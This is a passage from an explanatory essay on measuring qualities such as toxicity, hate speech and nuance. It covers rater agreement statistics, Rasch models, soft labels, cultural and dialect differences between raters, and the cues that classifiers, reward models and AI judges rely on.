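Schmer-Galunder and colleagues take the gain as evidence for their method, but they did not randomly assign raters or comments to the two methods. They describe the older data only as similar in size and labelled by crowd raters who followed a template and had no contact with the people who set the task. The two sets of labels therefore differ in raters, training and supervision, and may also differ in pay, wording and the comments themselves.

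The choice of comments alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose two raters each spot 80% of the curious comments and wrongly mark 5% of the others, with independent mistakes. Their expected kappa is 0.58 if half the comments are curious, but 0.33 if only 5% are. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues saw something similar in their weekly figures. Agreement on reasoning and compassion fell when a batch was unusually toxic, because the raters went looking for these qualities when there was little of either to find.

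Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence about a comment if they have already discussed how to label comments like it. If a group decided, for instance, that every question counts as curiosity, including "Can you even read?", its alpha would go up but its labels would get worse. The raters in this study saw their agreement scores every week, and one group got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour for working fast with good agreement. In the exit survey, one rater wrote that the raters had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on. The written definitions stayed the same after training, so the labels may partly measure working rules that only the group knew.

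Discussion can also correct mistakes. Some raters knew little about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching and could easily have missed a sarcastic remark about either. To find out which effect was larger, the researchers could test whether new raters who had never met the groups reproduced the labels using only the final written definitions. They could also compare the two groups' labels on the same comments, since the groups met separately. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha shows how well a rater aligns with the others, not how good the labels are. The pilots are better evidence in one respect, because their crowdworkers did not meet in groups. Better wording probably improved agreement in the pilots, though the lower end of the range hardly changed.

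The raters also had similar politics. Of the seven who answered a demographic survey, three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one declined to say. The study's main text instead mentions a single rater left of centre, but in both versions nobody identified as centrist or conservative. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and had a university degree. One wrote that it was very difficult to remain unbiased about far-right politics. The raters were judging which comments showed respect for opposing views and which treated opponents as inferior, so if they shared a blind spot, it would have raised their agreement. This study could not have detected how labels vary with raters' politics and background.

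### Averaging several raters

Developers can make up for low agreement by averaging several people's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability ρ of one:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The trained raters' alpha for constructiveness was 0.435. Treating that as the reliability of one rater, which is roughly right for ratings like these, the average of four has a reliability of

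4 × 0.435 / (1 + 3 × 0.435) = 1.74 / 2.305 ≈ 0.75

Eight raters would reach 0.86. The formula also implies that it takes seven crowd raters, at 0.314 each, to match four trained ones on constructiveness, and 28 to match them on curiosity. For someone who only wants reliable averages, a larger crowd might therefore be cheaper than ten weeks of meetings for some qualities but not others.

The formula comes from splitting the variation in one person's ratings into a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to that rater. If the total is 1, the shared part is 0.435 and the individual part is 0.565. Averaging four independent raters divides the individual part by four, to about 0.141, and leaves the shared part unchanged. The shared proportion is then 0.435 / (0.435 + 0.141), which is again 0.75.

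But "shared" does not mean "correct". Suppose that 0.300 of the 0.435 reflects how well reasoned the comments are and the other 0.135 reflects a common habit of mistaking formal prose for good reasoning:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average | Share of variation due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Adding raters improves the measure by removing noise, but past a certain point it only gives a more precise estimate of reasoning mixed with formality. I chose the split between 0.300 and 0.135 for illustration, and agreement data can't reveal the real split because both parts make raters agree. Discussion makes the problem worse because raters pick up each other's quirks, which raises the reliability calculated from the formula.

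### Raters as part of the instrument

Averaging has another weakness when thousands of people each label a few comments. One comment may happen to get four raters who are quick to see hatred, while another gets four who rarely see it, and the averages will differ even if the comments are equally hateful. The Measuring Hate Speech project, which built the eight-level scale from support for genocide to supportive speech, therefore measures the raters as well as the comments. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), the project's current paper, uses a faceted Rasch model. The method grew out of educational testing, where examiners have long needed to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the marker.

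Instead of relying on one yes-or-no question, the project asked raters ten questions about each comment, called items. They covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and hate speech overall. Most offered five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model is

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

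The left side is the log-odds that rater j, judging comment n on item i, chooses answer k over the answer one step less hateful. On the right:

- θ_n is how hateful comment n is, the number the project wants.
- δ_i is the difficulty of item i. Few comments call for genocide, so that item has a high value.
- α_j is the severity of rater j. The name is confusing, because a rater with high severity needs more convincing and calls fewer things hateful.
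- τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below it.

One comment in the project's reference set abusively tells an immigrant to learn the language. It scored 1.18. Setting τ to zero for simplicity, the odds that two imaginary raters move one step up the scale are:

| Item | Rater with α = 0 | Rater with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insult (δ = −0.94) | 8.3 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Violence (δ = 2.22) | 0.35 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |

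Both raters are much more likely to call the comment insulting than violent. The second rater's odds are lower than the first's by the same factor, about 2.7, on both items. The model assumes that this factor is the same for every item and comment, which lets it subtract a rater's severity from the score.

The subtraction works only if shared comments link the raters, either directly or through other raters. If nothing links Ann and Ben, nobody can tell whether Ann is lenient or just had milder comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave every rater 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set, and sent each comment outside that set to four people. This linked all 11,143 raters.

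The estimated reliability was 0.94 for both the comment scores and the raters' severity. That was enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, rather than the eight in the theory. In an earlier analysis of the reference comments, hostility was hard to separate from dehumanisation, and violence from genocide. But the items were in roughly the expected order of difficulty, from negative sentiment up to genocide, which is evidence of construct validity that an alpha cannot provide.

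Ordinary agreement between raters on the same data was poor. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, found an alpha below 0.5 for each of the ten items. Raters agreed better on which group a comment was about, with alphas above 0.6 for every kind of group except age. Agreement on the ten items rose when the researchers merged answers, for example by reducing the five options for dehumanisation to two. The raters' original answers were the same, so alpha depends partly on how finely the answer options are divided.

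Low alphas are compatible with a reliability of 0.94 because alpha measures how far individual raters agree on one item, while the comment score combines ten items from several raters and removes differences in how severely they rate. The 0.94 may still be too high, because if a rater's overall impression of a comment influences all ten answers (a halo effect), those answers provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Across the corpus, the insult and disrespect items correlated at 0.89. An earlier version of the paper says that a model allowing for dependence between ratings would give a more accurate estimate of reliability.

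The project's treatment of raters who didn't fit its model worries me more. Rasch measurement requires the data to fit the model, and researchers treat a poor fit as a fault in the items, the raters or the construct. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, the project dropped raters who rushed, failed to identify the groups under attack, or gave answers much more erratic or more uniform than the model predicted. This removed about a quarter of the raters and left 8,472. Many of those removed were probably careless. But a careful rater with a different idea of hatred, such as one more troubled by polite exclusion than by slurs, could also be classed as erratic. Removing such raters makes the single scale fit better and hides some of the evidence against it.

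The assumption that a rater's severity stays constant is also doubtful. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of the method hold severity fixed across subjects and ignore the order in which the rater sees them. But Jigsaw's raters were still finding new problems of interpretation weeks into the job.

The measurement model is nevertheless useful for finding faults that don't show up in agreement figures. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the project's ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to call comments hateful. A scale built only from the language models' answers ranked the comments much like the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. The language models also agreed far more than the human raters on the violence item, with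 an alpha of 0.76. But a developer who checked only the alpha would have missed that the item's five answers did not work as a scale for the language models. A higher answer should require a more violent comment, but the τ values were out of order, so it often did not.

This approach could also be used for qualities other than hate speech. A scale for nuance could begin with an easy item, such as whether the comment mentions a second point of view, and end with a hard one, such as whether it explains how the two views affect each other. If raters found the hard item easier, that would suggest that they or the researchers had misunderstood it.

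### Keeping the disagreement

The Rasch model removes differences in strictness from the final score. A growing group of researchers prefer to keep the differences between raters because they see them as information about the comment. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes the usual practice as a majority vote, which gives a comment the same label whether raters split three to two or agree unanimously. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that using only the majority label forces a model to make overconfident predictions about ambiguous cases.

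A majority vote also underrepresents minority opinions. If 30% of readers would call a certain kind of comment inflammatory, a panel of five random readers will have a majority for "inflammatory" only 16% of the time. Adding raters makes an average more reliable, but it pushes the chance of such a majority toward zero.

The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts with three raters each. If two raters call a post hate speech and one calls it merely offensive, the soft label is 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. The classifier then learns by minimising the cross-entropy

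−Σ p_c log q_c

where p_c is the share of raters who chose label c and q_c is the classifier's predicted probability for it. The loss is smallest when the two match, so a classifier that reports 0.67 for this post does better than one that reports 1. Developers don't even need new training software. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing one rater's label at random on each pass through the data has the same objective on average.

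Some evidence suggests that soft labels help. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the benefit of correcting bad labels from that of keeping the spread of answers. On ambiguous data, keeping the spread added another 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. However, the data were images, and people may disagree about a blurry picture for different reasons than about an insult.

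Evidence on text comes from a 2025 competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. One task was to predict the spread of labels, and another was to predict what each individual rater had said. The results of the second task, where lower is better, were:

| Dataset | Raters | Error when always guessing the commonest label | Error of the best system |
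|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in replies, nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The datasets measure error differently, so errors can only be compared within a row. The large gains came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. Irony is closer to nuance or provocation because it depends on what the author meant, and on that dataset the best system still predicted individual raters' labels wrongly 29% of the time.

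The three best systems overall predicted each rater's labels first, then added up the predictions to get the spread. For the winning system, examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped, which suggests that age and gender are poor substitutes for knowing how someone rates. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues note, the competition did not test whether the systems could predict the labels of new raters. A company that wants to know how the public would judge a comment needs a system that can do this.

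A soft label has the same weaknesses as the panel that produced it. With five raters and a true share of 30%, the observed share is typically off by about 20 percentage points, though these errors partly cancel when a classifier learns from thousands of comments. If all the raters are liberals from one metropolitan area, their labels show only how liberals from that area disagree. Some disagreement also comes from slips and misreadings rather than real differences of opinion. VariErr, one of the competition's datasets, offers a way to separate the two. Four raters labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the rater who gave it rejects it on a second look, and more likely to be a defensible reading if they stand by it.

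Which differences between raters to keep depends on how the quality is defined. If raters split evenly on whether a comment offers a second point of view, some of them have probably misread the comment or the instructions, because the answer depends on the comment's content. Whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion depends partly on the readers, so a split can accurately reflect how they differ. Adjusting that score for how strict each rater is would remove part of what it should measure. A developer who keeps the split must still decide whether a comment that would drive away three readers in ten belongs in the training data.

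## Differences between cultures, political groups, dialects and languages

If raters in Sydney call a comment hateful and raters in Singapore do not, they may hold different standards, so that the same insult bothers one group more than the other. They may also understand the comment differently, for example because it contains a slur that people know in Sydney but not in Singapore. If the labels come from a classifier instead of people, the classifier may make more mistakes on the English of one city, even though readers in both would agree about the comment.

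The remedy depends on the cause. Using raters who know the slur will fix a misunderstanding, and better training data may fix a faulty classifier, but neither will settle a disagreement about how much rudeness is too much.

### Telling the causes apart

The Rasch model that Kennedy and colleagues used for hate speech can help separate these causes. If two groups of raters differ only in strictness, the gap between their log-odds should be the same on every question. A question that breaks this pattern shows differential item functioning, meaning the groups answer it differently even after allowing for each group's strictness.

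Suppose raters in two countries judge the same batch of emails in which employees contradict their managers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the emails are equally disrespectful and all raters within a country are equally strict.

| Question | Country A: yes | Log-odds | Country B: yes | Log-odds | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it insult the manager? | 73% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
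| Does it mock the manager? | 50% | 0.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Does it overstep the writer's position? | 27% | −1.0 | 73% | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Raters in both countries say yes half the time on average, so comparing averages would show no difference. But country B's raters are one unit more lenient on insult and mockery. If they were equally lenient on whether the emails overstep the writer's position, only about 12% would have said yes. In fact, 73% did. They seem to regard contradicting a manager as disrespectful in itself. A "disrespect" score that adds up the three answers would mostly reflect insults in country A and insubordination in country B, and subtracting each country's severity would not fix this.

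This reading assumes that insult and mockery mean the same thing in both countries. The numbers fit equally well if the question about overstepping kept its meaning and the other two shifted, so researchers need an outside reason for treating certain questions as fixed. Sachdeva and Boudol faced this choice when they compared language models with human raters, and they aligned the two scales on the question about sentiment. On that basis, the models had a relatively low threshold for calling comments "hate speech" and a relatively high one for calling them "dehumanising".

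The pattern of the gaps gives clues about the cause:

| What researchers see | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same gap on every question and every text | One group is stricter |
| A gap on one question, across all texts | The groups have different ideas of the quality |
| A gap on a few texts, across several questions | The groups understand those texts differently |
| A gap in a classifier's scores but not in people's ratings | The classifier errs for one group |

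These are only clues. For instance, a gap that appears only in comments about one religion could come from different knowledge of that religion or different feelings about it.

Another common test uses factor analysis, which treats each rating as

rating = ν + λη + ε

where η is the underlying quality, ν is the rating that a text gets when η is zero, λ is how steeply ratings rise with η, and ε is error. Researchers force ν and λ to be equal across groups and check whether the model then fits the data significantly worse. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied this test to ratings of hate speech, and invariance failed between age groups and between people with different personalities. More and less conscientious raters, for example, differed in how they judged violent tendencies in a comment. Several of the p-values lay between 0.01 and 0.05 and there were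 many comparisons, so some of these differences may be luck.

### Beliefs and identities among American raters

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts contained harmless swearing, for example in a complaint about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The raters also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

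Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (−0.57, the strongest correlation). Conservatives also found those posts less racist than liberals did (−0.44), but they found the swearing somewhat more offensive (0.17). Part of the −0.57 correlation probably arises because the scale and the ratings measure the same attitude. The scale covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and the writer of one of the posts asks why there is no white history month.

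Evidence about African American English was much weaker. Raters' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with how racist they found posts in the dialect, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave raters no definition of "offensive" or "racist", so the results show how people use the everyday words. A written definition might have narrowed the differences.

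Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 Americans, who rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They estimated how much each trait changed the odds of calling a comment toxic, holding the other traits constant:

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Religion very important, against not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+, against not | 1.64 |
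| Has been a target of toxic content, against has not | 1.48 |
| Parent, against non-parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority, against not | 1.13 |
| Conservative, against liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman, against man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has seen others targeted, against has not | 0.78 |

Opposite differences may be cancelling out in the result for politics, which would explain why it seems to contradict Sap and colleagues. If conservatives mind anti-Black posts less than liberals do and swearing more, the two groups' average ratings over a mixed collection of comments could easily match. A developer who checked only those averages might decide it was safe to use a panel without conservatives, such as the one that labelled respect and reasoning for Jigsaw.

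People also disagree about qualities other than toxicity. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to look for 19 basic values, including humility, tolerance and tradition, in 5,211 posts from X. Everyone agreed that a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Even after training and a qualifying test, the rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post averaged only 0.20. That figure understates their agreement because it leaves out cases where both raters found no values.

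For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.17 with those of individual people. Fine-tuning it on the raters' consensus raised the correlation to 0.29, and adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33. This last step improved the correlation more for Republicans and men, which suggests that the consensus had represented them less well.

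### Raters in different countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Agreement was low both within regions (0.09 to 0.14) and between them (0.09 to 0.11). It was highest, at 0.18, within a group defined by similar moral values rather than by region. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose half the comments as ones that Jigsaw's original raters had probably disagreed about.

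Comments that named a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, divided the regions most. The regions' majority votes on these comments had an average standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the comments picked for disagreement. But deciding each of the eight regions' votes by coin toss would give about 0.46. With as few as three raters per region, it is hard to know how much of the split comes from different regional standards and how much from disagreement within regions.

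Raters in North America, Oceania and western Europe were the most likely to say they did not understand a comment, even though every comment was in English. They said so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Fluent speakers may notice more often that they have missed a reference, or people working in a second language may be reluctant to admit confusion in a paid task. Davani and colleagues dropped these answers from the later analysis, so the ratings they kept may reflect more misunderstandings from some regions than from others.

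*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gave raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States the same definition of hate speech. Five people per country labelled each of 1,580 posts, and the majority decided the country's label. The five countries' labels all matched on 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

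Some of this variation would arise between any two small groups. To allow for it, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 raters. Pairs of countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average, which was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for random groups. This is better evidence of a real difference between countries than the figures from *D3CODE*. But Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, and only Singapore's raters came from the platform Tictag, so the platform may account for part of the difference.

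Individual posts suggest different causes for the disagreements. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled an Australian post containing a slur for Aboriginal people as hateful. Most in Singapore and the United States did not, perhaps because they did not know the word. Researchers could test this by adding a note that explains the slur and asking again. Most Australian and British raters also labelled a Singaporean complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" as hateful, but most Singaporean raters did not. Singaporeans know who Malays are, so either their standards differ or they have heard much worse. Lee and colleagues read through the disagreements and attributed them mostly to sarcasm and to raters' own biases on divisive topics.

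### Errors that depend on language and dialect

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that tweets from German-speaking countries had a median Perspective toxicity score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. To test whether German speakers were ruder on Twitter or the language itself raised the scores, the researchers translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

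Translation software may clean up bad language, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. Perspective again scored the German versions higher. It also scored German Wikipedia summaries higher than English summaries of the same pages. More than 10% of the German results shared a few exact scores, which looks like a fault in the model. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a filter would have removed about ten times as many German tweets as English translations. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and later versions of Perspective may have behaved differently.

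A classifier can also make opposite errors within one country. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores for near-identical sentences. A sentence with an abusive Hindi word common in Indian tweets scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Because such errors can offset each other, the average score for Indian tweets could look fairly normal while the classifier missed abuse and flagged people for naming an ethnic group.

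Ghosh and colleagues searched for such words in 73 million tweets from seven countries and tested them in 33 template sentences. They then asked people in each country how offensive the words were. The answers mostly confirmed that the classifier was wrong. In Nigeria, however, people were more offended than the researchers expected by a set of words that included "feminist" and "junkie", so some of the classifier's apparent errors there reflected a difference in standards.

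Several studies since 2019 have found that toxicity classifiers flag African American English too often. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar problem in 17 reward models. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. When the request was in the dialect, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

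It is less clear whether reward models penalize the dialect itself. All 17 gave the translated answers lower scores than the mainstream originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, nine models gave significantly higher scores to the African American version and six to the mainstream one. In most of these pairs, the mainstream version was a human translation of a post written in the dialect, so some reward models may be reacting to awkward translation. Mire and colleagues also had to score the human-written texts without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to one.

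### Do nuance and balance travel?

The cross-country studies above measured offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. Epstein and colleagues came closer to measuring qualities like respect, but all their raters were American. None of these studies tested whether a nuance or balance score means the same thing in different countries, so the reasons to expect differences come from the definitions rather than from data.

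Jigsaw's definition of respect includes deference, which is a large part of good manners in some places but slightly embarrassing in others. "I think that figure is wrong" is an ordinary remark in an office where colleagues expect open disagreement, but a junior employee who said it elsewhere might cause offence. Ratings of nuance may also depend on how directly people express disagreement. "That may be difficult" can be a firm objection, and a rater who doesn't recognise it as one will miss the second point of view and mark the text as one-sided.

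Balance also depends on which questions people consider open. Most British readers would find an answer about Britain's handgun ban lopsided if it gave half its space to the case for private handguns, while many Americans would find an answer about their own gun laws lopsided if it left that case out. Two raters could both check whether an answer states each side's main argument and still disagree, because they have different sides in mind. Political tests often cover only American disputes, and developers who check a balance score only on those would not see this disagreement.

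### Steering a judge towards a user's values

A developer who wanted a score to reflect local standards could describe the user's values to the AI judge. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with six reward models and AI judges. The researchers created 288 imaginary users by combining answers to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, with preferences about style, such as warmth and brevity. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions. In some pairs the answers leaned towards opposite values, for example on the importance of religion, and in others they differed only in style. The reward models and judges had to pick the answer each user would prefer, in a total of 165,888 comparisons.

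The best judge's accuracy was about 75% when it received a user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements on values and four on style. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under the same condition. The higher accuracy shows that the task is possible, and the gap suggests that the judges had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile.

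Without a profile, the judges preferred answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and most preferred longer answers. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's favourite style, the judges chose the one that matched the style more often, by 33 percentage points. A religious user might therefore get answers in their favourite style that don't reflect their values.

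The six models were mostly small or fast ones from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better. *EVALUESTEER* also tests whether a judge can predict which answer a user would like. A judge could do that well and still give a "nuance" score that means different things in different cultures.

### One standard or several

People who want local standards can fairly say that a universal standard always reflects particular people's views. For example, in a small case study, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for the other raters, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

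A standard set for a group may not suit the people in it. Kumar and colleagues compared different Perspective thresholds for hiding comments with what people said they wanted to see. One threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for liberals, independents and conservatives did no better, and thresholds by age, the most useful trait, reached 44%. Individual thresholds reached 68%. This comparison overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the single threshold hid most of the comments, and the published figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right about 60% of the time. The researchers also seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same ratings. Even so, the results give little support for setting thresholds by demographic group.

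A group's tolerance of offensive posts can also harm other people. A classifier that adopted the standards of people with racist beliefs would expose Black readers to more anti-Black posts. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not by itself justify a different moderation policy for that group. They also decline to treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

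One compromise is to use the same rule everywhere but have people with local knowledge apply it. This works fairly well for slurs. The rule can be "expresses contempt for a group" in both Sydney and Singapore, and raters in each city can identify the words that do so. It works less well for balance, because a rule that an answer must cover every position with substantial local support would let a model leave out the case for gay rights in a country where few people dare to make it.

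The choice is harder to avoid in training than in moderation. A reader can set a personal threshold for hiding comments, and a developer can give a user's profile to an AI judge, but a filter on training data produces a single collection of text for all future users. Suppose five countries each object to a different 5% of the documents, with no overlap. Removing whatever any country objects to would discard a quarter of the collection, while removing only what all five object to would discard nothing.

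## What classifiers and AI judges respond to in a text

A scoring program can reach its score through anything in a text that tends to accompany the quality it is named after, whether or not the definition mentions it. Developers mainly use three kinds of program, which differ in what they read and where their standard comes from:

| | Trained classifier | Reward model | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
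| What goes in | A text on its own | A prompt and an answer | Instructions, a rubric, and one or more texts |
| Where the standard comes from | Raters' labels | People's choices between answers | The rubric, and whatever the model already associates with its words |
| What comes out | A number from 0 to 1 | A number with no fixed range | A grade or a choice, often with an explanation |

Perspective's toxicity classifier is a neural network with roughly 100 million adjustable weights that converts a text, as a string of characters, into a score. As *Critical Perspectives* describes, the target for each comment is the share of raters who called it toxic, and training adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to those shares. The written definition of toxicity affects the scores only through how the raters applied it.

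A reward model learns from pairs of answers of which a person preferred one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual method, which gives each answer a reward r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The prediction would be the same if the rewards were 102 and 101, so a reward is meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The training data also don't record why people preferred an answer. If the preferred answers were both longer and better argued, the model can learn to reward either length or good argument.

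Some newer reward models read both answers together and write out which is better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested both these and the older type on pairs of generally good answers, only one of which covered what a particular user cared about. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked that answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. General standards of quality evidently overlap only partly with what individuals want.

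An AI judge needs no labels, only a rubric written by the developer, from which the model generates a verdict. Some developers ask about the whole rubric in one prompt and others about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) runs its judges both ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares such choices across ten models. When the judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, changing the rating scale alone shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy hardly changed, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider the judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But leniency matters a great deal to a developer who keeps every text above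 a fixed grade.

### Swear words, identity terms and missing context

The 250 sentences in *Critical Perspectives* include 18 harmless ones with swear words, and Perspective rated all 18 as toxic. A remark that it was "so freaking crazy" that someone had surfed a 40-foot wave scored 67%, while "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" scored 36%. Perspective had probably learned that swearing usually accompanies abuse in comments, a cue that is useful on average but fails on friendly swearing and polite contempt. Detoxify, the open-source classifier from the browser experiments, has the same weakness. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

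Over the whole benchmark, Perspective flagged 34 sentences, about 25 of which the researchers considered harmless, and it caught only about nine of the 181 that they considered toxic. Its F1 score was 0.08. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers wrote the sentences to fool Perspective, so the 0.08 doesn't estimate how it performs on ordinary comments. For most of the toxic sentences, they kept only those that Perspective had scored below 0.5. They also supplied the human ratings themselves, and some are debatable. For example, they expected a high toxicity score for "You shouldn't think that way", which they counted as gaslighting. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored 0.61 on the benchmark after seeing a few examples, but the researchers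 hadn't designed the sentences to fool it. On 1,000 tweets from a standard hate speech test, its lead was much smaller, with a score of 0.52 to Perspective's 0.48.

A random sample is a fairer test. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowdworkers labelled about 3,000 tweets using Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. The researchers used a fifth of the tweets to choose a threshold, and Perspective reached an F1 of 0.63 on the rest. It scored a random toxic tweet above a random non-toxic one 86% of the time. These results are respectable, but as Hartmann and colleagues point out, agreement with such labels shows that a classifier follows Jigsaw's definition without showing that the definition is sound.

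Perspective does worse when researchers use it to measure a related concept. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), in *Incivility or invalidity?*, compared its scores with human coding of political incivility in congressional tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Perspective would get that score if, for example, only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it flagged only a third of the uncivil ones.

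Part of the problem may be that incivility was rare. Flagging every tweet gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of tweets that are uncivil. The best threshold does at least that well, so p was at most about 0.2. A low p lowers the F1 of even a fairly good classifier. But politicians can also be very uncivil without using the words that Perspective relies on. For example, "My opponent has never cared whether your children live or die" contains no swearing and no insulting noun.

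*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found that Perspective could not reliably distinguish the civility of three American news programmes over a month of broadcasts, although people saw significant differences between them. Among passages that people rated from civil to borderline, its scores were mostly noise. It also tended to score passages as less civil when they mentioned an identity, which is a serious fault in a measure of political debate because so much of that debate concerns groups. Jigsaw itself had reported early on that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Reliance on such cues may also explain some of the errors that affect particular dialects and countries more than others.

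Perspective also scores a text without information that a human reader would use, such as who wrote it, to whom, and in reply to what. "Nice work, genius" gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stalker. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation did not mention. That is about 80 or 90 words, so an essay that begins politely and turns abusive after that would be scored as polite.

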